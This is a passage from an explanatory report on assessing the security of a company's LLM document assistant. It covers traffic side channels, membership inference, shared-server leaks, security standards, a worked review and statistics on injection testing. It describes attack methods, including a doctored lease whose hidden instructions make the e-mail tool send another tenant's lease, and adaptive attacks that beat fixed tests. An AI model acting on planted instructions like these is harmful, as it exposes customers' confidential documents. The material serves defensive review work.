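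Each classifier's score reflected how many of the target conversations it caught and how many of its alarms were correct, with 100% meaning it separated target conversations from others perfectly. Classifiers scored above 98% on 12 models, according to the paper's table, though its text gives the number as 17. Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%) leaked less.

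The researchers also projected that, if only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering, a classifier could catch 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 models. Their sample is too small to establish that. Even if a classifier had flagged none of the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could be about 0.026%, or 2.6 false alarms in 10,000 conversations. At that rate, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct if it caught 20% of the targets. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the same research, also warns that these figures are projections.

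OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral add text of random length to each piece of the answer. Other providers declined to act or never replied. McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose partly because the defences worked unusually badly on it:

| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after | Price |
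|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding on each token | 97.5% | 92.9% | Somewhat more traffic |
| Tokens sent in batches of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Fake packets among the real ones | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Microsoft considers the risk that remains after padding no longer practical. That is plausible when an eavesdropper is looking for a rare topic, because a few more false alarms would outnumber the correct ones. It is less plausible when he is watching one person he already suspects. On most other models, batches of five removed most of the risk.

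Later research suggests that the problem goes beyond a single topic. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, recovered about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations on average. The attacker first collected many examples by using the same application. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, identified with 97.7% accuracy which of ten models had responded, and with 76.7% accuracy which of six kinds of prompt it had received. Both figures are probably higher than an eavesdropper would achieve in practice, because the classifier was given all the possible answers in advance and each kind of prompt had only ten examples.

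Timing can reveal the text even when sizes don't. In speculative decoding, a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together, so predictable text arrives in larger bursts. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) used these patterns to identify which of 50 known questions someone had asked. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) quotes updated accuracy figures of 78% to 100% when answers were fairly predictable. When answers were more random, accuracy ranged from 24% to almost 100%, depending on the guessing method.

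A defence therefore has to cover both size and timing. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) describes a defence for web browsing that used random delays and failed because attackers turned to the size and direction of packets. Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate hides much more but adds a lot of delay and traffic. One strong defence of this type increased delays on the Tor anonymity network by 78% and traffic by 135%, according to *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026).

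Many of Wrenfield's answers are short, so it could reduce overhead by sending each answer all at once, padded to one of a few standard lengths. For a 300-token answer generated at 50 tokens a second, the employee would wait six seconds instead of seeing the first words almost immediately.

### Whether a contract was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. For Wrenfield, that could reveal that a customer had a certain contract. Model inversion means using a model's outputs to infer unknown details of its training data. An attacker who knew the parties to a contract but not the rent could have the model score a series of possible rents, then pick the one it scored as most likely. That figure might just be a typical rent, though, and not match any real contract.

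Detailed scores help with both attacks. Suppose Wrenfield's API let a customer calculate the model's average loss on a contract, where a lower loss means that the model predicted the text better. An attacker has trained similar models, some with the contract in their training data and some without it. Their mean losses on the contract are 1.8 and 2.2 respectively, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the losses follow normal distributions and Wrenfield's model returns 1.85, that result is about 4.5 times as likely if the contract was in its training data than if it wasn't.

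If the API rounded the loss to the nearest whole number, it would return 2. That result is equally likely for both groups, so the attacker would learn nothing. If Wrenfield's gateway already refuses requests for log-probabilities to protect the model's parameters, customers can't calculate the loss at all.

Even with the exact score, the attacker may not be able to tell whether the contract was in the training data. If he had thought that 1% of contracts were, the evidence would raise his estimate for this one to only about 4%.

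One of the strongest known forms of membership inference compares a model with others trained with and without a given record. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) tested this attack on models with up to 1 billion parameters. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attack would identify the training text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The largest commercial models would be even harder targets, because few attackers could afford to train comparison models of that size.

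Some higher scores in other research may come from flawed test sets. If all the training texts were older than the comparison texts, a test could appear to detect membership when it was only detecting newer names and events. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *CheckMIABench* that researchers have had many difficulties building clean tests. They use models whose developers published both the training data and copies of the model saved partway through training. Texts used in training just before a copy was saved count as members, those used just after count as non-members, and both come from the same mixture of data.

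These results for huge training sets may understate the risk to Wrenfield, because its fine-tuning set is much smaller and training may have repeated each contract several times. The attacker can also use the public base model to check how predictable a contract was before fine-tuning. Researchers are developing attacks for this situation, as in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026).

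Differentially private training limits what any attack of this kind can learn. At each step, the developer caps the influence of each training example and adds random noise. For a training procedure M, any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set of outcomes S, the guarantee is

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, no output can raise the odds that a contract was in the data by more than a factor of about 2.7, so an attacker who was 50% sure beforehand could become at most 73% sure. If ε is 8, the factor is nearly 3,000, and the guarantee alone would hardly reassure a customer.

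The noise makes the model less accurate, especially on unusual clauses that appear in few contracts, and capping each example separately slows training. If one customer shared 500 leases and the guarantee covered each lease separately, the customer as a whole would have far weaker protection. Wrenfield should therefore treat all of a customer's files as one record. If that makes the model too inaccurate, Wrenfield should fine-tune on invented contracts instead.

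### Customers who share a machine

Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on the same physical machine. A confidential virtual machine encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. However, someone with enough control of the machine may still see which parts of memory the program uses.

Some inference servers save time by skipping weights that the current token hardly needs, so the weights they read depend on the text. *SparSEEty* (2026) used these memory-access patterns to reconstruct prompts and answers with high accuracy, even when the server ran inside a confidential virtual machine. The direct remedy is to switch off this optimisation, which makes answers slower.

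The tokenizer can leak in a similar way. *OTRO* (2026) hides the tokenizer's memory use but makes it 19.3 times slower. Tokenization normally takes about 7% of the time before the first output token, so the wait for that token would be roughly 2.3 times as long (0.93 + 0.07 × 19.3) if no steps ran in parallel.

Wrenfield could offer each of its most sensitive customers a dedicated server with its own cache and queue, but some of that server's capacity would sit idle. If a server costs $3,000 a month and normally serves 200 customers, each customer's share is $15, while a customer with a dedicated server would have to pay the full $3,000.

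### What a gateway can't fix

A gateway can remove scores and pad the answers it sends to customers. Cloudflare added padding at its own gateway without asking customers to change their software, although Zhang, Wu and colleagues argue that most applications can't add it because they would have to change how they stream text. Wrenfield also controls its gateway and web page, so it may be able to add padding too.

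The gateway can't change the packets from the vendor, because they have already crossed the network by the time they arrive. Wrenfield can choose a vendor that pads them or ask for complete answers instead of streamed ones. An eavesdropper on that connection would at least find it hard to tell which of the 2,000 customers a packet belonged to.

The gateway also cannot reliably conceal a shared cache behind it. Under load, Sun and Xiao needed 51 requests within about 76 milliseconds to test whether the cache held a 1,024-token text. A limit that allowed bursts of 20 would stop one account from doing this, but not three accounts working together. Random delays would have to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per response to reduce the attacker's advantage to 0.1, and they would also slow responses for every honest customer.

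If a contract has left traces in the model's weights, the gateway can only limit what outsiders measure. To remove the traces, Wrenfield would have to fine-tune the public base model again without that contract. Wrenfield can't inspect the vendor's caches or hardware, so it needs written answers from the vendor about who shares them.

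## How a review tests the controls and reaches a decision

A vendor's written answer is weak evidence, but for some parts of a system a reviewer can get nothing better. Reviewers collect the best evidence they can for each control, then judge whether it is good enough. Most reviews go through these stages:

1. Set the scope. Wrenfield's covers both models, the gateway, the system prompt, the document store and the e-mail tool, each with its version.
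2. Write a threat model. Wrenfield's includes the tenant with the doctored lease and the competitor who wants to copy the fine-tuned model.
3. Choose requirements that answer those threats, usually from a published standard.
4. Collect evidence that the system meets each requirement.
5. Attack the most important controls.
6. Rate each fault by what an attacker would need to exploit it and what they would gain.
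7. Decide whether the system may go into service, and name the person who accepts the remaining risk.
8. List the changes that will require a new review.

A table that links each requirement to a threat lets a reviewer quickly spot any threat with no control against it. RAND's guide, for example, lists removing sensitive data from inputs beside model inversion and membership inference.

The engineers who built the gateway shouldn't decide whether it passes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tell auditors to confirm that the people who manage an AI system don't control its assessment. The NSA recommends hiring outside experts to audit and attack a system that is ready to deploy. Outsiders know the system less well, so Wrenfield should give them its threat model and network diagrams instead of paying them to work these out.

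### Grades of evidence

Suppose Wrenfield says that only administrators can change its gateway's settings. A reviewer could accept any of these as evidence:

| Evidence | What the reviewer sees | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A written policy | A signed rule that only administrators may change settings | Nobody put the rule into practice |
| A configuration | A file that gives a user the read-only role | The software ignores the role for some functions |
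| An ordinary refusal | The read-only user's web page has no "save" button | The gateway accepts the same change through its API |
| A refusal under attack | The gateway rejects the change when a tester sends it directly to the API | A function nobody tested, or a later update |

Published audit methods accept evidence of different strengths. For audit policies, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* starts with confirming that the policies exist and finding out which executive signed them. The AIUC-1 standard lists a screenshot or a configuration file as typical evidence for a control that detects unusual use, according to the copy on myctrl.tools. LatticeFlow AI's *Rate Limiting* describes a test that sends a burst of requests and passes the system if it refuses at least one.

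A test can still prove less than a configuration file. A service that allowed 10,000 requests a minute would pass LatticeFlow AI's test if the burst was large enough, but a reviewer who read the file would see that the limit was far too high. The file's settings also apply at all hours, while a test covers a few minutes. For an important control, a reviewer should therefore read the configuration to learn the intended behavior, then attack the control to check that it works, because a control can fail silently, as when a flaw disabled the login on METR's web application.

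The exact wording of a requirement matters too. Requirement v1.0-C9.4.3 of OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Wrenfield could show a reviewer a monthly schedule and a log of new credentials even if the old ones all still worked. The reviewer should try last month's credential and check that the e-mail service rejects it.

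### What the main standards ask for

The NSA guidance of April 2024 predates most of the standards that companies can now choose from and is mainly of historical interest. It mixes instructions that a reviewer can test, such as requiring authentication for APIs, with untestable advice, such as promoting a collaborative culture between teams. The NSA expects organisations to adapt the guidance to their own circumstances.

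AISVS is much easier to test against. Xygeni's *OWASP Global AppSec EU 2026 Vienna* (2026) reports that OWASP released version 1.0 on June 24, 2026, with 514 requirements in 14 chapters. OWASP's page gives 191 requirements in 12 chapters. Xygeni's figures may come from a draft, since *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), an April commentary written before the release, also counted 14 chapters.

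OWASP assigns each AISVS requirement to one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that serve customers, process personal data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other targets likely to face sophisticated attackers. Wrenfield should aim for level 2. AISVS doesn't cover how to rate a fault or who should accept a risk, because OWASP deliberately left risk management to other frameworks.

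| Standard | Status | What it contains | Can a system pass or fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and allied guidance | Published April 2024 | Advice for organisations that run externally developed models | On some points |
| AISVS 1.0 | Published June 2026 | 191 requirements at three levels | Yes |
| Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | Published June 2026 | 18 areas of control, with audit steps for each role | Yes, though some steps check only documents |
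| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, with NIST reviewing comments in mid-November 2026 | Outcomes for securing AI, defending with AI and resisting attacks that use AI | No |
| NIST's control overlays for AI | In development, with no finished overlay listed at the end of May 2026 | Selections from NIST's general catalogue of security controls, adapted to AI | Probably, once finished |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard | Baseline security requirements for AI models and systems | Depends on the wording of each requirement |

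The Cloud Security Alliance released its matrix on June 22, two days before AISVS, according to its *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, the set that fits Wrenfield's assistant. Wrenfield is also a customer of the vendor, and the alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* suggest that customers obtain the provider's audit report and look for gaps that affect their own use. For example, the vendor's report might cover its data centres thoroughly but not mention whether two of Wrenfield's customers could share a cache.

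NIST's two projects are less useful for now. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the profile's outcomes are meant to be flexible enough for both mature and new security programmes. That makes the profile a good agenda for a planning meeting but a poor test. NIST intended to publish a fuller draft in 2026. It held three working sessions in April and May, and now calls the project the *Cyber SI Profile* on its web page, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence". The overlays should be more specific. In January, NIST (2026) circulated an outline of one for predictive AI, which would cover Wrenfield's invoice classifier better than its document assistant.

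ETSI is a European standards organisation, and Cyber Compliance Watch lists its standard among related guidance. European standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and for private companies the same is true of the other entries in the table. A contract can easily require one, and OWASP encourages buyers to cite specific AISVS requirements when they evaluate vendors. If the property firm's contract requires AISVS level 2, Wrenfield has to meet it.

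The main binding rule in this area is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires cybersecurity for high-risk systems, as Standard Intelligence's *Traditional Foundations* notes. The high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An assistant that answers questions about leases probably isn't high-risk, but it could become so if a customer used it to screen job applicants.

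These standards overlap, so a company that follows several may have to prove the same thing more than once. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a joint effort called MOSAIC in which standards bodies are linking equivalent controls. A reviewer could then record one good test and use it for several standards.

### Five faults at Wrenfield

Suppose reviewers spend two weeks testing a copy of Wrenfield's system, with invented documents, and find five faults. They rate a fault critical if no customer should use the system until Wrenfield has fixed it, and high if Wrenfield must fix the affected part or switch it off. A medium fault can wait until an agreed date if a temporary control is in place.

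| Fault | Test | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers can reach the inference server without the gateway | Send a request to its port from the internet, an office laptop and another internal server | The request from the internet failed. The other two got answers, and the gateway's log had no record of them | High |
| A read-only user can change gateway settings | Use a read-only key to send the command that raises a customer's limit | The limit rose from 60 requests a minute to 6,000 | Critical |
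| Limits count requests, not tokens | Send 20 requests of 100,000 tokens each within a minute | The gateway accepted all 20 | Medium |
| The fine-tuned model returns log-probabilities | Request them with an ordinary customer's key | The answer included them for the five likeliest tokens at each step | Medium |
| The e-mail tool still works after the model has read an untrusted document | Replace the model with a script that opens a lease, then tries to attach another tenant's lease | The e-mail arrived in a test inbox with the other lease attached | High |

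The settings fault is critical because a read-only user could remove every limit and might be able to get the vendor's key. It resembles the missing permission check that Check Point described in LiteLLM. Wrenfield should install a fixed version and move the administrative functions to a private network. The reviewers then need to retest every administrative function, since the software may check permissions on some and not others. If the gateway has 40 of these functions and three roles that shouldn't have access to them, the reviewers need to send 120 requests and confirm that all of them fail. They also need to send the same 40 requests as an administrator and confirm that they succeed, in case the others failed for a reason other than permissions. Someone should also search the old logs, because an intruder may have used the fault before the reviewers found it.

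The open port would also be critical if strangers on the internet could reach it. As it is, a visitor on the office network could use the model without limits or filters. The fix is an allow list plus mutual TLS. In the retest, the reviewers repeat the three requests and also try to connect without a certificate.

At 100,000 tokens each, 20 requests use all 2 million tokens that Wrenfield's servers can process in a minute, but only a third of the customer's request limit. Wrenfield can limit each customer to two requests at a time while its engineers build a token limit. If the token bucket refills at 40,000 tokens a minute and also holds only 40,000, a customer can never submit a 100,000-token contract. If it holds 120,000, the customer can submit one immediately, and the gateway should refuse the other 19 when the reviewers repeat the test. If Wrenfield runs several copies of the gateway,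 the reviewers should spread the requests across them to check that the copies share one count.

Customers don't need log-probabilities, and NSA advises that APIs return only the minimum data a task requires. The gateway should accept only request fields on a permitted list. A list of banned fields would be weaker, because an update to the inference server might add a new field that reveals the same scores. The reviewers should then test the gateway by requesting log-probabilities and logit bias at every endpoint, for both streamed and complete answers.

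The OWASP AI Exchange warns that limits on outputs may not help if the attacker can use the same model or a similar one elsewhere. Anyone can use Wrenfield's base model, which is public, but removing log-probabilities still helps protect the contracts used for fine-tuning.

To fix the e-mail fault, Wrenfield has to set the recipient and the permitted documents before the model reads the lease, and make the document store and the e-mail service enforce those choices. In the retest, the script searches for other leases and tries to attach one, paste its text into the e-mail and change the recipient. Each attempt should fail, and a normal e-mail should still go through. The script stands in for a model that an attacker fully controls, so the reviewers don't have to find wording that would mislead the real one.

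### What a failed attack proves

One of Wrenfield's engineers objects to the high rating for the e-mail fault. Before the review, her team had sent the assistant 300 doctored leases, and the model had ignored the hidden instructions in all of them.

Suppose each attempt has the same chance, p, of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all 300 fail is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.0099. If the true success rate were above 1%, a run of 300 failures would happen less than 5% of the time, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. For other numbers of attempts, if all of them fail, the bound is about three divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures.

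A rate of 1% is not very reassuring, because the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and Wrenfield has 2,000 customers who all receive documents from strangers. If one of the 300 test leases had worked, the bound would have been about 1.6%. The team could not then fix that case, send the same 300 leases again and claim 1%, because it would have adjusted the system to suit the test.

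The calculation also assumes that the 300 attempts are independent, which may be false. They might have come from ten techniques, each with 30 different wordings. If all the wordings of a technique succeed or fail together, the team has run only ten independent trials, and ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%.

A larger problem is that an attacker doesn't pick attempts at random from the team's collection. Suppose one wording in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. A team that tries 300 random wordings has a 74% chance of finding none that work. An attacker who finds one, perhaps by practising on Wrenfield's public base model, will succeed every time. The attacker can also learn from each failure, so the chance of success may rise with each attempt. Failed trials from a fixed set, however many there are, can't put a limit on what such an attacker can do, which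 is why Nasr and colleagues could break defences that had done well in their developers' own tests.

Testers therefore need to try adaptive attacks, but a standard may not require them of every company. In March 2026, a draft chapter of OWASP's AISVS, *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*, required tests with known attacks on high-risk functions at level 1, and adaptive attacks only at level 3. Wrenfield is a level 2 company, so the draft would not require adaptive attacks there, even though its assistant reads documents from strangers. Wrenfield should still pay someone to spend a few days trying to defeat its particular defences, and record whether they succeeded and how long they took.

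An attack may also fail for reasons unrelated to the model or its defence. If Wrenfield's software dropped white text when it converted the leases, the model never received the hidden paragraphs, so the result doesn't show whether it would have resisted them. The team can check for this by reading the text the model received. It can also run the same attacks with the defence switched off. If they still fail, the original result isn't evidence that the defence works.

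Repeating a test matters much less for firewalls and permission checks, because they normally respond the same way to the same request. If the gateway rejects a read-only user's command once, sending it another 299 times adds little. The reviewers would do better to use that time to test other commands, roles and routes.

The engineer's 300 tests are useful evidence that the model usually resists simple injections. They don't justify a lower rating, because nothing else would stop the e-mail if the model failed once.

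### The decision and who accepts the risk

The reviewers' first recommendation is to wait, because of the settings fault. Three weeks later, Wrenfield has fixed and retested everything except the token limit. It now approves the system on these conditions:

- Each customer may have only two requests in progress until the token limit passes its retest, which must happen within 30 days.
- E-mail stays off for customers' own software, where no employee can check a message before it goes out.
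- Wrenfield obtains the vendor's latest audit report within 60 days and asks about anything relevant that it leaves out, starting with caches. If the vendor won't answer, Wrenfield stops sending it documents that customers have marked confidential.
- The approval ends after six months.

Some risk remains even if Wrenfield meets every condition, because a doctored lease could still make the assistant report the wrong notice period. NSA tells organisations to document the risks they accept. Wrenfield's record should describe what could happen, who would be harmed, why the company accepts the risk, what would make it reconsider and when the acceptance expires. A record that said only "We accept the risk of prompt injection" would be too vague to be useful.

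NSA also recommends that the person accountable for the organisation's security be accountable for the security of its AI systems too. At Wrenfield, that is the head of security, who should confirm that the evidence is complete and the controls are in place. But the head of product should accept the remaining risk, because she benefits from the launch, controls the budget for further fixes and can switch the assistant off. If the head of security accepted it, the product team could ship a risky feature and leave somebody else responsible for the consequences.

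Wrenfield can't accept every risk on its customers' behalf. A wrong notice period would hurt the property firm much more than it would hurt Wrenfield. Wrenfield should tell customers about the risk in plain words and let each firm switch off e-mail.

### When to review again

In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, the minimum is an assessment every year and after any significant change. For a system that changes weekly, a full review after each change would be unaffordable, and an annual one would usually describe a system that no longer exists. It is more practical to decide beforehand which tests each kind of change requires:

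| Change | What Wrenfield repeats |
|---|---|
| A new release of its own model | All tests of the model's behaviour, including injections and jailbreaks |
| A new version of the vendor's model | The same tests, plus a check of which fields the API returns |
| An update to the gateway or inference server | Permission checks, limits, permitted fields and direct access to the port |
| A new tool or document source | The threat model, then the scripted test with the new tool included |
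| A change to the system prompt or a filter | Injections, jailbreaks and wrongful refusals |
| An incident, or a published flaw in software it uses | The affected controls, and a search of the logs for earlier use |
| The end of a risk acceptance | The decision itself |

Wrenfield can automate many of these tests and run them before every release. The draft chapter of AISVS called for a similar, version-controlled collection of attack prompts to run on every model update. Automated tests are good at catching faults that have returned. They need new attacks from time to time, or developers will gradually tune the system to pass them.

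The NSA recommends being able to return quickly to the last version that worked. Wrenfield should keep an earlier release of each component, but check that reinstalling it won't restore a flaw. For example, if a gateway update caused an outage a month after the review, the obvious version to reinstall might be the one that let read-only users change settings.

### From meeting a standard to being secure

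A company that has passed an assessment may tell customers that its system is secure. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. **The standard covers every serious threat to the system.** AISVS covers threats specific to AI, and the preface to its March draft, OWASP's *Preface*, leaves general problems such as SQL injection to OWASP's older standard for web applications. A gateway could satisfy every AISVS requirement and still have the flaw in its key check that exposed LiteLLM's database.
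2. **Each requirement describes a control that would stop the threat.** A draft requirement from HITRUST, an organisation that certifies companies' security, asks for limits on the total number and rate of API calls. Wrenfield's gateway would have met it with a daily quota added to its 60 requests a minute, even though one customer could still overload the servers with long documents. It would also have passed LatticeFlow AI's burst test.
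3. **The evidence shows that the control works.** This is often false when the assessor accepts a policy or a screenshot.
4. **The company is still running the system that the assessor examined.** An engineer's test server may never have been on the list, and the vendor may have changed its model since.
5. **A control that stopped the assessor's attacks will stop other attacks.** This is a fair assumption for a firewall rule, but a poor one for a model's resistance to prompt injection.

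No assessment can establish all five, so meeting the standard never proves that a system is secure. Failing a well-written requirement is much stronger evidence that a system is insecure, because it usually means the system has a specific weakness that somebody can fix.

The best argument for checklists is that people forget ordinary things under pressure. Many of the incidents in 2026 began that way, for example when somebody forgot to revoke a key. A checklist would probably have led reviewers to three of Wrenfield's five faults by making them ask who could reach the model, who could change the settings and what the API returned. HITRUST covers the first question by requiring restrictions on every route to a production model, including APIs, the application and any agents or plugins.

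Checklists are most useful early. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) argues that a team should use AISVS while designing a system, as web developers have done with OWASP's older standard, instead of waiting for a penetration test to find what it left out. If Wrenfield had asked in the first week who could choose an e-mail's recipient, it could have built the tool differently with almost no extra work. After launch, the same change may mean rewriting the client program and retraining customers.

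A common objection is that most companies can't check most of the requirements. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* estimates that teams that use a model through an API control perhaps 10% of what AISVS describes, since they can't inspect the training data or attack the vendor's model freely. That figure is a rough guess about a draft of the standard, and it is too low for Wrenfield, which also runs its own model. But the objection is right about the parts of the system the vendor controls. Wrenfield can ask the vendor about the requirements it can't check, but it should record the answers as promises rather than test results.

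Checklists also take time. At half an hour per requirement, all 191 would take more than 95 hours, which might leave a small company with no budget for attacking the system. Wrenfield should skip requirements for components it doesn't have, accept documents as evidence for minor controls, and save at least half its time for the gateway, the e-mail tool and the boundaries between customers.

### Do reviews reduce incidents?

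Supporters of testable standards mostly argue from how security failures happen. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard reasonably argues that a policy document doesn't prove that a control works, and that companies need technical evidence on matters such as agents' permissions and emergency shutdown. He works for LRQA, which sells security testing, and he gives no incident figures. AISVS 1.0 was less than six months old in early December 2026, so there had been little time to compare companies that adopted it with those that didn't.

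Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway. Companies that pay for reviews probably also install updates faster and employ more security staff, so they might have fewer incidents even if the reviews achieved nothing. But they also keep better logs and notice more attacks, which could make them look worse. METR, for example, might never have reported its theft if it hadn't eventually noticed it.

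A better study would take similar companies that all plan to have a review, choose at random which go first, and have the same outside team attack all of them six months later. The study would measure the faults that team found, so researchers wouldn't have to wait for real incidents or rely on companies to report them. An insurer or a large cloud provider could run it, since either has enough customers and would save money if reviews worked.

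A test of expired logins could have revealed that METR's server was open, and a review of unrevoked keys could have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM. But the right check is easy to choose after an attack, and reviewers would have had to pick it from hundreds beforehand. These cases are a good reason to include both checks in a review, but Wrenfield can't use them to estimate how many incidents its two weeks of testing will prevent.
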